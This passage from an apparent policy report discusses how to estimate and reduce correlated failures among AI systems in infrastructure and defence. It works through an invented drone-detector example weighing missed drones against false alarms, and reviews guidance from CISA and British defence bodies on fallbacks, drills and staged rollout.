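Simulations can supply more cases, although they leave out much of what happens in the field. The Gradient Institute suggests multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. If two detectors both miss 0.2 per cent of simulated threats and the factor is three, the planner should expect them both to miss 0.6 per cent in the field. The factor is a matter of judgement, so the result is still an estimate, though a more cautious one.

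A planner with no joint test results still has to estimate how likely the systems are to fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for groups of AI checkers that vote, sensibly treats checkers' failures as potentially highly correlated when they share a model family, instructions or source documents, unless test data justify a lower estimate. It also measures the correlation separately for each subject, since two checkers may fail together on one kind of question but not on another.

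### Rehearsing a loss

Staff can rehearse the loss of a supplier by switching off its products on a chosen day and trying to keep the service running. They should rehearse the loss of each model separately, because products from two suppliers may both stop if they use the same model. The planner records how long the switch to the fallback takes, how much of the work the fallback can handle and how many mistakes it makes. These figures come only from the operator's own drills.

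CISA recommends that operators have a way to return AI-run processes to ordinary automation or manual control, and that they set performance thresholds below which they stop using the AI. It also says incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace an AI system. In *From Code to Concrete*, the cyber-risk specialist Kolasky calls for stress tests of the infrastructure that AI depends on. One company's drill cannot show what would happen if a popular model failed and thousands of customers turned to the same rival provider within an hour. Finding out would require the rival to test its spare capacity and share the results.

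The fallback is often a person, who uses a different method from a neural network and can notice things it can't sense. But CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a danger because the AI missed it. If a control room engineer last balanced the grid by hand three years ago, a planner who looks only at the staff list will overestimate that fallback.

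CISA suggests training staff to check AI results against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors or their own senses. The Ministry of Defence says training should include unusual situations that force people back to older ways of working. In both kinds of exercise, staff should reach their own conclusions before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise, the drill may measure only how readily they agree with it.

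Even skilled staff can't replace an AI if there are too few of them. Suppose a port's AI screens 2,000 containers a day and an inspector can examine 40. The port would need 50 inspectors to replace the AI fully. If it has kept ten, they can examine only a fifth of the containers, and managers should decide in advance which fifth. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in.

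An organisation can measure how far its staff's skills have declined only if it tested those skills before introducing the AI. People also often supervise a new system more closely during a trial than they will later, and the Gradient Institute notes that this extra supervision may hide problems that appear once it ends.

### An invented example with false alarms

The numbers in this example are invented. The air base faces 1,000 hostile drones a year, and its sensors also pick up 100,000 harmless objects, mostly birds. Its first detector misses 2 per cent of the drones and raises a false alarm for 0.5 per cent of the harmless objects. If the base adds a second detector, an alarm sounds when either one reports a drone.

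The second camera network also misses 2 per cent of drones, including half of those that the first detector misses. The rule-based detector misses 8 per cent of drones, but only a tenth of those that the first detector misses.

| | First detector alone | With a second network | With the rule-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of the added detector | None added | 2% | 8% |
| Drones that no detector reports | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
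| Missed drones a year | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms a year | 500 | 800 | 3,500 |

The first network's misses have a correlation of about 0.49 with the second network's, but only 0.01 with the rule-based detector's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a less reliable safeguard can deserve priority over a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of other safeguards. That holds here for missed drones, but false alarms can reverse the ranking.

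Adding the second network to the first detector catches ten more drones but produces 300 more false alarms, or 30 per extra drone. Adding the rule-based detector catches another eight drones but produces another 2,700 false alarms, or about 338 per extra drone. Leaving aside the cost of buying and running the equipment, the best choice depends on how much worse a missed drone is than a false alarm.

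| Harm from one missed drone | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 30 false alarms | First detector alone |
| Between 30 and about 338 false alarms | Add the second network |
| More than about 338 false alarms | Add the rule-based detector |

If the commander considers a missed drone as harmful as 500 false alarms, the rule-based detector is the better choice at its assumed rate of 3,000 extra false alarms a year. It stops being worthwhile above 4,300 a year, or 4.3 per cent of harmless objects. If it also costs more to run, the limit is lower.

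The result depends on how common threats are. If only ten hostile drones came each year among the same 100,000 harmless objects, the rule-based detector would catch one more drone than the second network about every twelve years. Each additional catch would come with nearly 34,000 extra false alarms. This is why CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the number of real events.

Frequent false alarms can also make people careless. The eight extra drones that the rule-based detector catches are only 0.8 per cent of the year's thousand, so its advantage would disappear if the extra false alarms led staff to dismiss even 1 per cent of genuine alarms. The base might avoid this by having a camera operator check the alarms that only the rule-based detector raises. Three thousand such alarms a year is about eight a day, which one person could manage if the drones were still a few minutes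 away.

The base can easily measure false alarms by running a candidate detector silently beside the current one for several months. It would learn less about missed drones, because a drone that no detector reports may leave no record. The joint miss rate is also the least certain number in the example. A test with only 20 drones that got past the first detector could not rule out that the rule-based detector actually missed 32 per cent of such drones. If it did, it would raise about 750 false alarms for each extra drone it caught, instead of 338, and the commander would do better with the second network.

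The commander has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one drone, because measurements cannot settle that, and should preferably do so before seeing which product the answer favours. The base must also keep someone who can revise the second method's rules when drones change. If only one engineer understands those rules, the method depends on that engineer staying.

### What published guidance asks for

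British military aviation guidance comes close to recommending a second method. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) suggests that designers use safety monitors built with traditional techniques to keep a system's behaviour within limits. For drones whose AI keeps adapting in service, it mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches. The authority considers it infeasible to test AI in all foreseeable conditions, which is a strong reason to add a monitor that engineers can check more thoroughly. But the authority does not ask designers to measure whether the monitor and the AI fail on the same cases.

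Under the Ministry of Defence's directive, major and higher-risk systems need a recorded argument for using AI instead of another approach, and designers should consider how the wider system would cope if the AI failed. The directive's rules on requirements and architecture do not call for a second method. When the ministry issued the directive, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could be a natural place for a rule calling for one.

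CISA says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. It recommends a return to ordinary automation, which is a form of method diversity, although CISA does not use the term. None of CISA's guidance, the aviation authority's notice or the public text of the US memorandum NSPM-11 requires a buyer to measure how independently its systems fail.

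The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends checking AI with different methods where feasible, such as human review and rule-based checks, and treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* uses measured correlations to choose which checkers vote. Buyers don't have to follow either proposal.

One can reasonably object to making such measurements compulsory. Two rival suppliers may not want a buyer to test their products side by side, and a test with 20 relevant failures is too imprecise to support a strict pass mark. A regulator could start by requiring buyers to report the number of joint failures alongside each system's accuracy, without setting a limit.

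Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to act before AI is so deeply embedded in infrastructure that changing course becomes too expensive. They compare AI with the internet, which utilities began connecting to their systems in the 1990s, and say the utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Their argument is a good reason to map dependencies now and keep existing manual controls, which would cost far more to rebuild later. It is a weaker reason to buy a second AI system immediately, because a better one may be available within months.

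### Spending on testing or staged rollout instead

A planner could instead spend the money for a second method on more testing of the first. If testing and repairs halved the first drone detector's miss rate, the base would miss ten drones a year, the same number as with the second network, and might have no extra false alarms. It would be much harder to match the rule-based detector, because that would require removing nine tenths of the misses.

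Testing is also useful whichever system the base buys. CISA recommends starting on equipment built for tests, then moving to realistic systems that include the actual hardware, and only then to live operation. The Gradient Institute also recommends a limited, closely supervised trial before full use. Each stage exposes more people to possible harm, so it makes sense to find as many faults as possible early.

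A staged rollout is even cheaper. It can catch an update that fails quickly, as CrowdStrike's did, but not a defect that lies dormant for months, like the one in Microsoft's email servers. It also would not stop an enemy who had secretly found a weakness and saved it for the first day of a war.

Some functions may not need AI. CISA tells operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose a newer, more complicated one. An operator that keeps a simple pressure switch avoids both the risk of a shared AI failure and the expense of guarding against it.

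In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues for judging AI by its benefits minus the losses from accidents and disruption. By that measure, a hospital's appointment software may need only staged updates and a printed list of the day's patients. A second detection method is easier to justify for a drone detector protecting a military base's runway, because an enemy can look for the detector's mistakes and the base may have no time to fix them during an attack.
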